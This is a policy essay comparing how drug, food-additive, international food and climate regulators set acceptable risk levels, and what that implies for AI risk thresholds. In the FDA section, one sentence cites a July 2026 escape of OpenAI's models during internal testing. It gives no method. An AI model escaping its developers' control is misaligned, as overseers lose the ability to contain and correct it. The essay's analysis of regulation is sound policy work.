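*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. It finds that in these older industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that their products meet that standard. This is only loosely true of medicines, because the FDA judges each drug's risk without setting a level in advance, but companies still have to persuade the FDA that the risk is acceptable.

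The main gain from an FDA-style regime for AI would be an agency that could refuse to let a model out until it was satisfied with the evidence, which Anthropic and OpenAI currently judge for themselves. The agency could also apply the same test to every developer in its jurisdiction, which would weaken the argument that a careful company only loses ground to a careless one. It would have options between unrestricted release and a ban, as the FDA did with natalizumab. For example, it could allow only registered users to use a model's most dangerous functions, and cut off access if the company stopped reporting problems.

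An AI agency could also act before a product reaches the market. The FDA has power over clinical trials as well as sales, and it halted natalizumab's trials in 2005. A similar power over training and internal testing would cover incidents such as the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models, which may fall outside the EU's AI Act.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that drug-style approval would fit frontier models if regulators applied it simplistically. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed substance for a stated use, a model has countless uses, and other companies may modify it or build it into their own products. Delay is another drawback. The FDA took six months to approve natalizumab the first time, whereas Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November 2026. If a model would help researchers find treatments, a long review would make patients wait longer for them.

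These problems look manageable. An agency could approve a model for certain uses, require a new review after major changes, and give urgent cases priority, as the FDA does. The lack of reliable frequencies is a harder problem. The FDA made a rough but usable estimate from three infections among some 3,000 patients, then improved it by tracking what happened after the drug returned to the market. An AI agency could learn about common harms, such as bad medical advice or small-scale fraud, in the same way, but it could not wait for engineered pandemics to happen before estimating their risk. For those, it would have to rely on indirect tests and expert opinion, as companies do now, although it would have no financial interest in an optimistic reading.

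Withdrawing a model would also be less reliable than withdrawing a drug. Biogen could stop shipping natalizumab, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Approval would have to be stricter for such a model because a mistake would be permanent.

The main difference is who bears the risk. A patient who chose natalizumab in 2006 knew about PML, hoped for fewer relapses, and could stop the treatment. If an attacker uses an AI model to build a biological weapon, most of the victims will not have chosen the risk, and many may not have benefited from the model. The FDA's comparison of benefits and risks works best when both fall on the same people.

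The FDA sometimes considers risks to people other than the patient. With opioid painkillers, it takes into account misuse and overdose among anyone who might get the pills. This is the closest parallel to a misused AI model, and it is not encouraging, because opioids the FDA had approved helped start an epidemic of addiction. That harm built up over years, which gave regulators time to respond, but an AI-assisted attack might happen too quickly for that.

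An AI agency would need to set a limit on the risk to people who have not agreed to it. The FDA can mostly do without such a limit and leave its tolerance unstated, partly because patients can refuse a drug they find too dangerous. People exposed to a dangerous AI model can't refuse individually. If the agency simply weighed their risk against other people's benefits, case by case, they would have little protection from an official who valued the benefits highly.

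## Food: legal standards and international votes

Unlike patients, who can turn down a risky drug, shoppers can't easily refuse the chemical traces in their bread, because few know which chemicals are there. In 1958, the US Congress addressed one such risk itself by setting a limit of zero for food additives that cause cancer, instead of leaving the FDA to weigh each case.

### Congress sets the level at zero

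The Delaney Clause, named after James Delaney, the New York congressman who proposed it, bars the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it. Congress passed an almost identical clause for colourings in 1960. FDA scientists decide whether tests show that a substance causes cancer. If they find that it does, the agency must refuse the additive, however small the dose or great the benefit.

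*FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988), a history by a former FDA chief counsel, reports that the agency's parent department opposed the ban at first. The department dropped its objection once a revised text confirmed that FDA scientists would interpret the animal tests. By 1960, its secretary, Arthur Flemming, was defending the ban before Congress, arguing that nobody knew how to find a safe dose of a carcinogen. He promised to return to Congress if scientists learned how.

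Few acceptable risk levels have been approved so clearly. A member of an elected body with authority over American consumers proposed the level, the body adopted it, and only that body could change it.

### Better instruments make the rule stricter

In 1955, a chemist who found less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide in a food sample usually reported zero. Within a few years, new methods were more than a thousand times as sensitive. FDA researchers who surveyed American food between 1980 and 1982 found residues of 60 chemicals, and Merrill calculates that 1955 methods would probably have missed 39 of them.

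Toxicologists were also testing more substances and finding more carcinogens, many of them natural, including some in mouldy peanuts, charred meat and fermented drinks. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated that diet played a part in nearly a third of cancers, but that chemical additives, including pesticides, caused no more than 1 percent. Congress had left the clause unchanged, but these findings meant that it now threatened far more of the food supply, often where a ban would bring little benefit.

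In 1977, the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after a Canadian study found tumours in male rats. Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested, and Congress blocked the ban for two years. By 1988 it had renewed the block four times. Congress kept the general limit of zero but would not apply it to a product that many voters wanted.

### Who chose one in a million

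Regulators eventually replaced zero with a figure that came from a dispute over beef. Farmers used diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that causes cancer, to make cattle grow faster. In 1962, Congress allowed such drugs as long as an approved test found "no residue" in the meat, so how much of a drug people could eat depended on how sensitive the test was. Rodricks, a former FDA scientist, points out in his memoir *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that the agency could end up permitting more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one because the potent one was harder to detect.

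The FDA's solution was to choose a risk small enough to ignore, work out the dose that would cause it, and require a test that could detect that dose. The second step needs some arithmetic, because animal experiments can measure a lifetime risk of tumours only down to about 1 in 10. Suppose that a daily dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight gives tumours to an extra 1 in 10 rats. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, a risk of 1 in 1 million corresponds to

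10 × (0.000001 ÷ 0.1) = 0.0001 mg per kilogram.

Other formulas fitted the animal results equally well but gave very different risk estimates at low doses. The FDA chose the proportional formula because it was unlikely to understate the risk.

In 1961, Nathan Mantel and William Bryan of the National Cancer Institute needed a figure to illustrate their method, and called a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million "virtually safe". Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, reports that when asked how he chose the figure, Mantel answered, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The FDA proposed the same figure for livestock drugs in 1973. Rodricks credits the later change to 1 in 1 million to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief lawyer, who suggested it after long discussions with Rodricks and other scientists. Rodricks calls it a policy choice rather than a scientific one.

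The FDA adopted Hutt's figure in 1977 and explained it two years later. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, an online collection of extracts from the agency's notices, includes the explanation. Many commenters had said that 1 in 100 million was needlessly strict, and the FDA agreed that it kept useful drugs off the market for little gain in health. The agency wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs Congress had meant to allow. It found it "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000" and chose the stricter level.

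### What the choice meant

The difference between those two numbers is large when we apply them to a whole country. In the table, we assume that 340 million people all run the maximum risk from one substance over a 70-year lifetime.

| Lifetime risk | Extra cancers over a lifetime | Extra cancers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (proposed in 1973) | 3.4 | One every 20 years or so |
| 1 in 1 million (adopted in 1977) | 340 | About 5 |
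| 1 in 10,000 (the alternative) | 34,000 | About 490 |

These figures are upper bounds, because most people would eat less of the substance than the calculation assumes, and the true risk at low doses could be zero. Five cases a year would be undetectable among the roughly two million cancers that American doctors diagnose annually. But the limit applies to each substance separately, so if people ate a hundred such substances, each at the limit, the total would be about 490 cases a year, the same as for one substance at a risk of 1 in 10,000.

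The public had little influence on the figure. Merrill notes that a federal court struck down the 1977 rule because the FDA had not let people comment on changes made after the proposal. The agency tried again twice and issued a final rule in 1987. Under that rule, eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), which is still in force, a risk of 1 in 1 million counts as no significant increase in cancer.

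By then the number was in use far beyond meat. Kelly, a consultant who thought it made cleaning up hazardous waste far too expensive, asked officials at many agencies where it came from, and none could produce a document. She argues that the FDA meant 1 in 1 million as a level below which a risk needed no further attention, and that others came to treat it as the maximum acceptable risk. A former FDA lawyer told her that people had repeated it until it looked like firm policy. Her claim that only two people commented on the figure is hard to reconcile with the FDA's account of many comments, unless the two sources refer to different rounds of comment.

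Regulators did not apply the FDA's one-in-a-million figure everywhere. An appendix published by the National Academies lists industrial emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tolerated in the 1980s, including those from some lead smelters, at a risk of 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times higher. Far fewer people live beside a smelter than eat beef, so the total harm may have been smaller, even though each neighbour faced a greater risk.

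### Two courts refuse an exception

Cooper's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* describes how each step made the FDA more confident in estimating risks. Cooper was the agency's chief counsel when it defended the new figure in 1979. In August 1986, the FDA went further and approved two cosmetic dyes that its own scientists had found to cause cancer in animals. A panel of government scientists put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. Even if all 340 million Americans used both dyes, those limits would mean 0.02 extra cancers over a lifetime from Orange No. 17 and 38 from Red No. 19.

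The FDA argued that the law does not apply to trivial matters, and that any risk below 1 in 1 million was trivial. Merrill cites a congressional committee's finding that the commissioner and his staff were at first unwilling to use this argument, and writes that the White House budget office appears to have played a significant part in the agency's decision to adopt it.

The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the approvals and won in the D.C. Circuit in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The judges agreed that the risks were trivial, noting that eating one peanut containing the permitted level of a mould toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. But they ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had considered and rejected letting experts permit minute amounts. They quoted Flemming's view that elected representatives should examine the evidence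 before anyone relaxed the ban.

The judges also saw that a limit of zero could make people less safe. The ban covers only cancer risks, so a manufacturer that can't use a dye with a cancer risk of 1 in 20 million may switch to one that poisons 1 user in 10 million. The judges left that problem to Congress as well.

The next case involved four pesticides that the EPA had allowed in processed food before anyone knew they caused cancer. When the EPA found out, in 1988, it kept the approvals because it considered the risk negligible. In practice, that generally meant a risk of 1 in 1 million or lower, according to Congress's auditor, the GAO. The Ninth Circuit held in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) that this too violated the Delaney Clause. A spokesman for California's farmers told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that growers could probably replace these four but were nervous about which pesticides would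 be next.

Neither court found that 1 in 1 million was too much risk. They found that the agencies had no authority to accept it.

### Congress changes its mind, partly

In 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. In *The Consequences of Consensus*, a critical study of the new law, Cross considers its standard for decisions perhaps the most striking part. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposure to a pesticide, including in drinking water and at home. It must normally add a further tenfold safety margin to protect children.

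The statute does not contain a number, but the House committee explained in its report that the EPA treated a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million as negligible, and that the committee expected this level to satisfy the new standard. Nineteen years after the FDA adopted Hutt's figure, legislators had finally considered it and let it stand. This came close to ratification, though a committee report is not law.

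Congress also limited how much risk benefits can justify. The EPA may continue to allow an existing pesticide that exceeds the standard if, for example, losing it would seriously disrupt the food supply, but the lifetime risk may be at most twice the normal limit. The FDA has no such ceiling when it weighs a medicine's benefits against its risks.

Additives and colourings stayed under the old rule, in which Congress had set the limit at zero. In January 2025, the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and cherries, after campaigners petitioned it in 2022. The dye causes tumours in male rats through a hormonal process that the FDA says does not occur in people. The agency had banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 but, despite the zero limit, allowed it in food for another 35 years. It gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to stop using it.

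### The acceptable daily intake

For most chemicals, regulators use a different method, because they assume that a small enough dose does no harm at all. They look for the highest dose that has no harmful effect on animals and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. If the no-effect dose is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight (an invented figure), the limit is

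10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 mg per kilogram,

or 6 mg a day for an adult who weighs 60 kg.

Two FDA toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, introduced the hundredfold safety factor in the early 1950s. Scientists now usually explain it as a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than animals, multiplied by another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others. Lehman and Fitzhugh did not claim to have derived the factor, and in their 1954 paper they called it "a good target but not an absolute yardstick". *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk* reproduces the passage.

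The method is easy to apply and has worked tolerably well for 70 years. But an acceptable daily intake does not show how likely harm is at the limit, or how much more likely it would be with a safety factor of 50. Those who set the intake therefore judge a risk acceptable without having to state how large it is. The FDA acknowledged this in its 1979 notice, which contrasted safety factors with the need to "squarely" face the level of risk from carcinogens.

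### Codex: experts assess, governments decide

Food crosses borders, so countries have an interest in common limits. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the United Nations' food and health agencies set up in 1963, writes international food standards. More than 180 governments belong to it. It divides the work between two groups:

1. A committee of scientists, who serve as individuals and not as delegates of their countries, estimates an acceptable daily intake and recommends limits on residues in food.
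2. Governments discuss the recommendation and decide whether to adopt it. They try to reach consensus, but a majority of the votes cast is enough.

A dispute over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, severely strained the arrangement. The United States, Canada and Brazil allowed the additive, while the European Union and China did not.

The scientists based their estimate on a study of six healthy men, in which a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect on the heart. They divided this by 50 and rounded down to 1 microgram per kilogram. By that estimate, a 60 kg adult could safely take in 60 micrograms a day. The proposed limit for meat was 10 micrograms per kilogram, so that adult would have to eat 6 kg of pork a day to reach the acceptable intake, or about 670 grams of kidney, for which the limit was 90 micrograms per kilogram.

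The EU's food safety agency objected in 2009 that six volunteers were too few to support any acceptable intake. China pointed out that its people eat far more offal, including lungs, which had no proposed limit. The international scientists reviewed the Chinese data and stood by their advice.

### Sixty-nine votes to 67

After four years without consensus, the Commission put the limits to a vote in July 2012 and adopted them by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied and the limits would not have passed.

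The EU argued that a global standard needs broad support, and that such a narrow result showed there was none. It also maintained that the safety questions remained open, but no one on the losing side claimed that anyone had broken the rules. Many Europeans also had an objection that toxicology could not settle. Ractopamine does not treat any disease, so they saw no reason for consumers to accept even a small risk, or for animals to suffer, to make pork cheaper.

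Supporters had a good reply, since the Commission's scientists had reviewed the drug several times and found the limits safe, and a consensus rule would let a few large importers block any standard they disliked. A vote also gave small countries an equal say. But one vote per government is a crude way to find out what the people exposed will accept, since China, with 1.3 billion people, had the same single vote as a small island country.

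A similar vote in 1995 had adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 to 29. Neither result persuaded the losing governments to change their laws. A majority vote can set the standard, but it seems a poor way to decide whether people should tolerate a risk when nearly half of the voting governments think they should not.

### The right to choose a stricter level

Codex standards do not bind countries directly, but they have legal weight under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, in force since 1995. A country that follows a Codex standard can presume that its rules comply with the agreement, but it has to justify any stricter rules with a scientific risk assessment. The 2012 decision, which passed by two votes, therefore shifted the burden of proof onto the countries that banned ractopamine.

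The same agreement lets each country choose its own "appropriate level of protection", which many members call the "acceptable level of risk", according to a note in the agreement. In a 1998 dispute over Australian limits on imported salmon, the WTO's appeal judges confirmed that each country makes this choice itself and may choose zero risk. The country must still show that the risk is real, avoid arbitrary differences between similar cases, and restrict trade no more than its chosen level requires.

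The EU failed the first of these tests when it banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the judges ruled that it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment, but they did not rule that Europeans had to accept more risk. The EU kept the ban anyway, and the United States responded with tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. A rich trading bloc can absorb such tariffs to keep its chosen level of protection, but a small exporting country might have to give in.

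### What carries over to AI

The most useful model is the division of work at Codex, which gives risk assessment and the other parts of a regulatory decision to different bodies. A committee of the National Academies separated the two in 1983. At Anthropic, the same two executives judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide whether to go ahead. If one group of independent scientists assessed every developer's models, governments could disagree about how much risk to accept without relying on a company's estimate.

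The separation between science and policy is never complete. Scientists have to make assumptions where data are missing, and the D.C. Circuit observed that choosing among them is partly a matter of policy. The dispute over the six volunteers was partly about who should get the benefit of the doubt. An AI body modelled on Codex would need to publish such assumptions so that governments could see which judgments the scientists had already made for them.

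The first number proposed for a standard can also last for decades, whatever its author intended. Mantel wanted a figure for an example, and a number derived from it still applies to livestock drugs. California's minimum of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured may be becoming fixed in the same way, as New York has already copied it. Some permanence is useful, because a company can't easily change a familiar number when a release is due. But whoever proposes the first probability for an AI catastrophe should record the reasons for it and set a date to reconsider it.

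The 1 in 1 million risk level should not be applied to frontier AI without adjustment. It refers to separate cancers spread over a lifetime, and few governments would be as willing to accept the same expected number of deaths from a single attack.

A ban on models that give weapon-makers any help would probably run into the same problems as the Delaney Clause. As tests improved, evaluators would find that almost every model gives a little help, and developers would press for exceptions. A limit above zero that a legislature had openly adopted might last longer.

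Food regulators have a large advantage over AI evaluators because they have data on how harm changes with dose. They can feed a chemical to rats at high doses, count the tumours and estimate the risk at lower ones, although equally good formulas give different estimates for small doses. AI evaluators have no comparable data on how deaths rise with a model's ability. They also cannot easily copy the safety factor, because nobody knows what a hundredth of a capability would be. They could perhaps apply one to something countable, such as the number of unverified users allowed to access a dangerous function.

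Each country's right to choose its own acceptable level of food risk is the hardest part of the system to apply to AI. Chinese inspectors can turn back a shipment of American pork, so each country's choice mostly affects its own consumers. If one country accepts a high risk that an AI model will help someone start a pandemic, people in every other country bear that risk too.

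## Climate: a temperature limit adopted by governments

Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so a country can't choose its own level of climate risk as it can with additives in pork. Governments have therefore looked for a common limit. In 2010 they agreed to keep the rise in global temperature below 2°C relative to pre-industrial levels, and in 2015 they added the aim of limiting it to 1.5°C. Few decisions about risk have had the formal backing of so many governments, but those governments never decided how sure they wanted to be of staying below either temperature.

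### A number nobody meant to propose

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the 2°C figure to working papers by the economist William Nordhaus from 1975 and 1977. Nordhaus thought it reasonable to keep the climate within its natural range, and estimated that warming of 2 or 3°C would make it warmer than at any time in the past several hundred thousand years. He called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory". By 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion, and in his later models, which weighed costs against benefits, the optimal warming was about 3.5°C.

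In 1990 an international advisory group of scientists revived the 2°C figure for a different reason. It expected the risk of grave damage to ecosystems to rise rapidly above that level. Two years later, governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system" but doesn't define "dangerous".

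The German government's advisory council on global change, known as WBGU, tried to fill the gap in 1995, shortly before the treaty's members held their first conference, in Berlin. In its *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), the council first decided how much change people and nature could tolerate, then worked backwards to the emissions that would stay within those limits.

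It started with the warmest global average of the recent geological past, 16.1°C. It added half a degree and subtracted the temperature of the day, 15.3°C:

16.1 + 0.5 − 15.3 = 1.3°C of further warming.

The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C, which brings the total to 2°C. Without the added half degree, the total would be 1.5°C, the limit that island states would spend years fighting for. The council described the half degree as a precaution, but it raised the limit, and a safety margin would normally lower it. The council explained that it had set its bounds generously to avoid exaggerating what climate policy had to achieve.

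The council also limited the cost of damage and adaptation to 5 percent of world output, although economists thought that 3 to 5 percent would disrupt society badly. Because this limit applied to the world as a whole, it could be met even if a small country were ruined. The council warned that Bangladesh and the island states could suffer far more than the average.

The advisers acknowledged that their own views of what was desirable had shaped the bounds. The English summary, WBGU's *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995), calls the analysis a "Gedankenexperiment", or thought experiment.

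### From Luxembourg to Cancún

European environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 25 June 1996, partly to settle the EU's position for the next climate conference (Hansard, 1996). They declared that warming should not exceed 2°C. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* describes them as the first political body to formally support the limit, and names Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, among them. Jaeger and Jaeger credit Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, later chairman of the German council, with persuading her.

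The ministers cited the serious risk posed by such a temperature rise, and especially by its speed. They concluded that atmospheric carbon dioxide should stay below 550 parts per million (quoted in Hare, 2008). Later research showed that this concentration would probably lead to considerably more than 2°C of warming, so the ministers' guide to emissions was too loose to meet the temperature limit they had adopted.

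Supporters of the 2°C limit had defended it as the edge of the natural temperature range and as the point where warming becomes dangerous. In 2005 the EU added the argument that the limit's benefits outweighed its costs. Jaeger and Jaeger reworked the figures the EU had quoted and found that those figures, if accepted, supported a limit of 1°C or even 0.5°C.

At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, a group of leaders drew up an accord that recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The conference took note of the accord but did not adopt it. Jaeger and Jaeger observe that politicians believed they were following science, while the scientists who had introduced the limit treated it as a political matter. Each group could regard the other as responsible for choosing the limit.

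Governments formally adopted the limit a year later in Cancún, Mexico, according to the German foreign policy institute SWP (2013). They accepted 2°C only on the condition that they would review it periodically (Fischlin's *A new science-policy interface* (2016)). The first review had to consider a limit of 1.5°C, which small island states and the poorest countries thought essential to their survival (Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015)).

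### Why the scientists would not define "dangerous"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, declined to settle the limit. *Climate Change 2001* (IPCC, 2001) explains that science can provide essential evidence for deciding what counts as dangerous, but that such decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". IPCC (2007) repeats the passage.

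Even if scientists could predict the effects of 2°C perfectly, they would still have to decide whether losing most coral reefs was worse than the cost of preventing it, and whether a danger to Tuvalu should count as a danger to the world. In practice, their predictions differ widely. Jaeger and Jaeger report that experts in one study put the chance of a major Atlantic current breaking down this century at anywhere from 0 to 80 percent.

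As part of the governments' review, scientists and officials met from June 2013 to February 2015 in what the UNFCCC called a structured expert dialogue. The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) records 53 speakers, about 260 questions from governments and more than 330 answers. A separate group of negotiators then considered what to do with the results.

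At the first session, Chris Field of the IPCC divided the question of dangerous warming into four parts:

- Which effects do governments want to avoid?
- In what kind of future world, for example a richer or a poorer one?
- With what probability?
- For whom?

He explained that because the science was uncertain, governments had to agree on the probability of avoiding a given harm. They discussed the other parts at length but never agreed on that probability.

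The report rejected the idea that 2°C was a guardrail below which everyone would be safe. At 0.85°C of warming, people were already suffering harm they could not adapt to, and at 2°C the sea might eventually rise by more than a metre. Holding warming to 1.5°C might save up to half of the coral reefs and keep sea-level rise below a metre. The report therefore described 2°C as a "defence line" and urged governments to push it as low as possible.

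It also set out the case against a lower limit. The evidence on 1.5°C was weaker, and the policies would cost more. Most plans for meeting that limit relied on exceeding it for a time and later removing carbon dioxide from the air, partly by growing energy crops on land that might otherwise produce food. Some of the necessary policies might also slow poverty reduction.

The advice to lower the temperature limit went slightly beyond the evidence, because it resolved uncertainty in favor of those at risk from warming rather than those who would pay to prevent it. That choice is defensible, and the report presented it as one that governments "may wish" to make.

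### How the island states won 1.5°C

By 2009, more than 100 vulnerable countries had called for a 1.5°C limit, and from 2011 the islands and the poorest states kept inserting it into the draft treaty. Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015), by an adviser to the government of St Lucia, reports that negotiators for larger countries were still surprised when the issue came up at the Paris conference in December 2015.

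Saudi Arabia objected most strongly. *1.5* (2015), a newsletter that the campaign group Climate Action Network published at the conference, accused it of trying, with support from Oman and China, to block clear conclusions from the review. But support for the lower limit grew, and 114 governments backed it by the middle of the conference. Barbados' environment minister, Denis Lowe, said that failing to include the limit in a meaningful form would amount to rejecting his people's right to exist.

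Accounts differ on what turned this support into treaty text. *1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas, 2016) mainly credits the expert dialogue. Washington Monthly attributes it to diplomacy that divided developing countries. These countries were jointly pressing rich ones for more money and stricter duties, but China, India, South Africa and Brazil opposed 1.5°C. When the EU and the United States joined a coalition led by Tony de Brum of the Marshall Islands, they helped the islands and split the developing countries' alliance. Climate Home News found rival claims about whose idea the coalition was.

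Both accounts can be true. The dialogue gave the islands an official finding that 2°C was unsafe, and the coalition gave powerful countries a reason to act on it. The islands also benefited because climate conferences normally decide by consensus, so the French hosts could not let larger countries outvote them. The Codex commission, by contrast, has decided questions about food by narrow votes.

Small island states had asked for a limit "well below 1.5 degrees", according to the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*. The Paris Agreement instead commits countries to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The title of IIED's *A symbolic victory on 1.5 degrees for LDC Group in Paris* reflects that compromise. Still, the people most exposed to the risk moved the global limit closer to the one they wanted. Nobody outside the companies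 has yet done this with an AI developer's threshold.

### The probability inside the target

Scientists can show the risk that governments accepted by converting the temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated the increase at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. A government that wants to stay within the limit even if the true figure is near the top of that range has to accept a smaller budget.

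The assessment gave these budgets for 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2020. The last column assumes emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year.

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Chance of exceeding it | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 500 | 12.5 |
| 67% | 1 in 3 | 400 | 10 |
| 83% | About 1 in 6 | 300 | 7.5 |

Two governments could both support 1.5°C and disagree by 200 billion tonnes, or five years of the whole world's emissions, about what it required.

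The Paris Agreement does not specify a probability of staying within its temperature limit. The IPCC publishes several and, in keeping with its view of its role, does not choose among them, so in practice analysts do. At the expert dialogue, a scientist from Britain's Hadley Centre presented pathways with a 50 percent chance of staying below 2°C, while the dialogue's report gave a carbon budget for a chance above 66 percent. In the IPCC's vocabulary, 66 percent is the threshold for "likely". A convention for describing uncertainty has thus often set the risk that the world accepts of exceeding the limit, much as Mantel's illustrative figure did for cancer.

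These odds allow far more risk than the 1 in a billion chance per flight-hour that American regulators accept for catastrophic aircraft failures, but the two are not quite comparable. Unlike the harm from a crash, the harm from warming mostly grows gradually, so a world at 1.6°C is only somewhat worse off than one at 1.5°C. The probability of exceeding 1.5°C would matter far more if doing so triggered a sudden and irreversible change. Scientists can't rule out such thresholds, though they don't know exactly where they lie.

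The budget has shrunk quickly. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists that tracks emissions, estimated that 170 billion tonnes remained from the start of 2026 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That was about four years of emissions at the 2025 rate, and one of those years has almost passed. Most of the fall from 500 billion tonnes is due to emissions since 2020, and much of the rest is due to newer estimates of past warming and of the effect of other gases.

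### A court's opinion and a limit about to break

The Paris Agreement left some doubt about which temperature was the real goal. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, addressed this in an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court considered 1.5°C to be the "primary temperature goal" that countries had agreed under the treaty. It relied on later conference decisions, especially those of 2021 and 2023, in which governments had resolved to pursue the 1.5°C limit.

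The court also found that countries have limited freedom over their national climate plans. They must exercise due diligence, and the plans must be capable of contributing adequately to the goal. A country that breaches its obligations may owe compensation. The opinion isn't binding, but it gives lawyers and national judges an authoritative reading of the treaty. It does not settle how likely a country's plans must be to succeed.

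The 1.5°C limit thus gained firmer legal status just as the world was about to exceed it. An island negotiator quoted by PINA, a Pacific news service, noted that warming had reached 1.5°C in 2024. The limit refers to a long-term average, usually taken over 20 years, so a single year does not breach it. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil that a temporary overshoot was now "inevitable" by the early 2030s at the latest (Eco-Business' *Jamaica and small islands warn COP30 that 1.5 target is a ‘lifeline’*).

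The UN Environment Programme published a report on this overshoot in 2026. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) replied on 2 September that governments should not read the report as a reason to give up. The alliance's *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026) cites the court's recognition of countries' legal obligations and calls on them to make any overshoot small and brief, then return below 1.5°C as fast as possible.

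This is better for the islands than abandoning the limit, since every tenth of a degree affects them. But a limit that countries may exceed and later return to depends on later governments being willing to remove carbon dioxide on a vast scale. A researcher who studied the history of climate targets with Nils Markusson argues on the website Skeptical Science that each new way of framing the goal has encouraged new hopes of future technology.

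### An arbitrary number or a useful one?

In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, Pielke asks why governments chose 2°C and not 3, 2.5 or 1. He traces the choice directly to the German statement of 1995. In *History of the 2°C climate target*, Randalls (2010) traces it further back, to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed from the 1970s. The half degree in the German calculation and the shifting reasons given for the target over the years both support the criticism that it is arbitrary.

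Jaeger and Jaeger accept that neither science nor economics singles out 2°C, but defend it as a focal point. If a dozen strangers had to meet in Paris at noon without having arranged a place, many would go to the Eiffel Tower because they would expect the others to go there. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works similarly. Nobody can prove that 50 is better than 47, but a single round number lets everybody coordinate, and the fact that some drivers exceed it does not show that the number was wrong.

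This is a good answer to Pielke's question, but it does not solve the harder problem. The strangers in Paris all want to meet, whereas a country may sincerely want the world to stay below 2°C and still prefer that other countries bear the cost. Agreeing on the number doesn't remove that temptation. Speed limits, unlike the temperature limit, are also enforced by police. Jaeger and Jaeger thought 2 was a much better focal point than 1.5, yet governments added 1.5°C five years later because the people at risk insisted on it, so convenience was not the only reason governments took up a limit.

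Adopting the limit did not stop emissions from rising. By 2013 they were more than a third above their 1992 level, according to SWP, and they were still rising in 2024. The EU, which adopted the limit first, eventually cut its own emissions by more than a third from their 1990 level. But the Paris Agreement lets each country write its own plan and has no penalty for countries that fall short. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

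The limit probably did some good. The expert dialogue warned of about 4°C of warming under business as usual, whereas in late 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C this century under existing policies. Much of that difference is due to cheaper solar panels and batteries, though climate policies helped lower their prices. The limit also gave courts, voters and vulnerable countries a public standard for judging a government's plan, without which a government could call almost any cut in emissions ambitious.

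### What carries over to AI

Climate change resembles the worst AI risks more closely than medicines or food do, because decisions made in a few countries put people in every country at risk. The temperature limit also shows that governments with very different interests can adopt a common limit before the science is complete. The IPCC's division of roles would suit an AI agreement for the same reasons that Codex's would.

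Such an agreement should state an accepted probability, which the temperature limit does not. A treaty that promised to prevent AI from causing a mass-casualty attack would sound absolute, but unless governments answered the third of Field's questions, it would leave the accepted probability unspecified, as California's law does.

Governments took 18 years to get from the treaty against "dangerous" interference with the climate to the formal adoption of 2°C, which would also be too slow for AI. They can check progress on climate with thermometers and emissions records, but AI has no such instruments, so inspectors would have to check something else, such as the safeguards that a common hazard scale requires.

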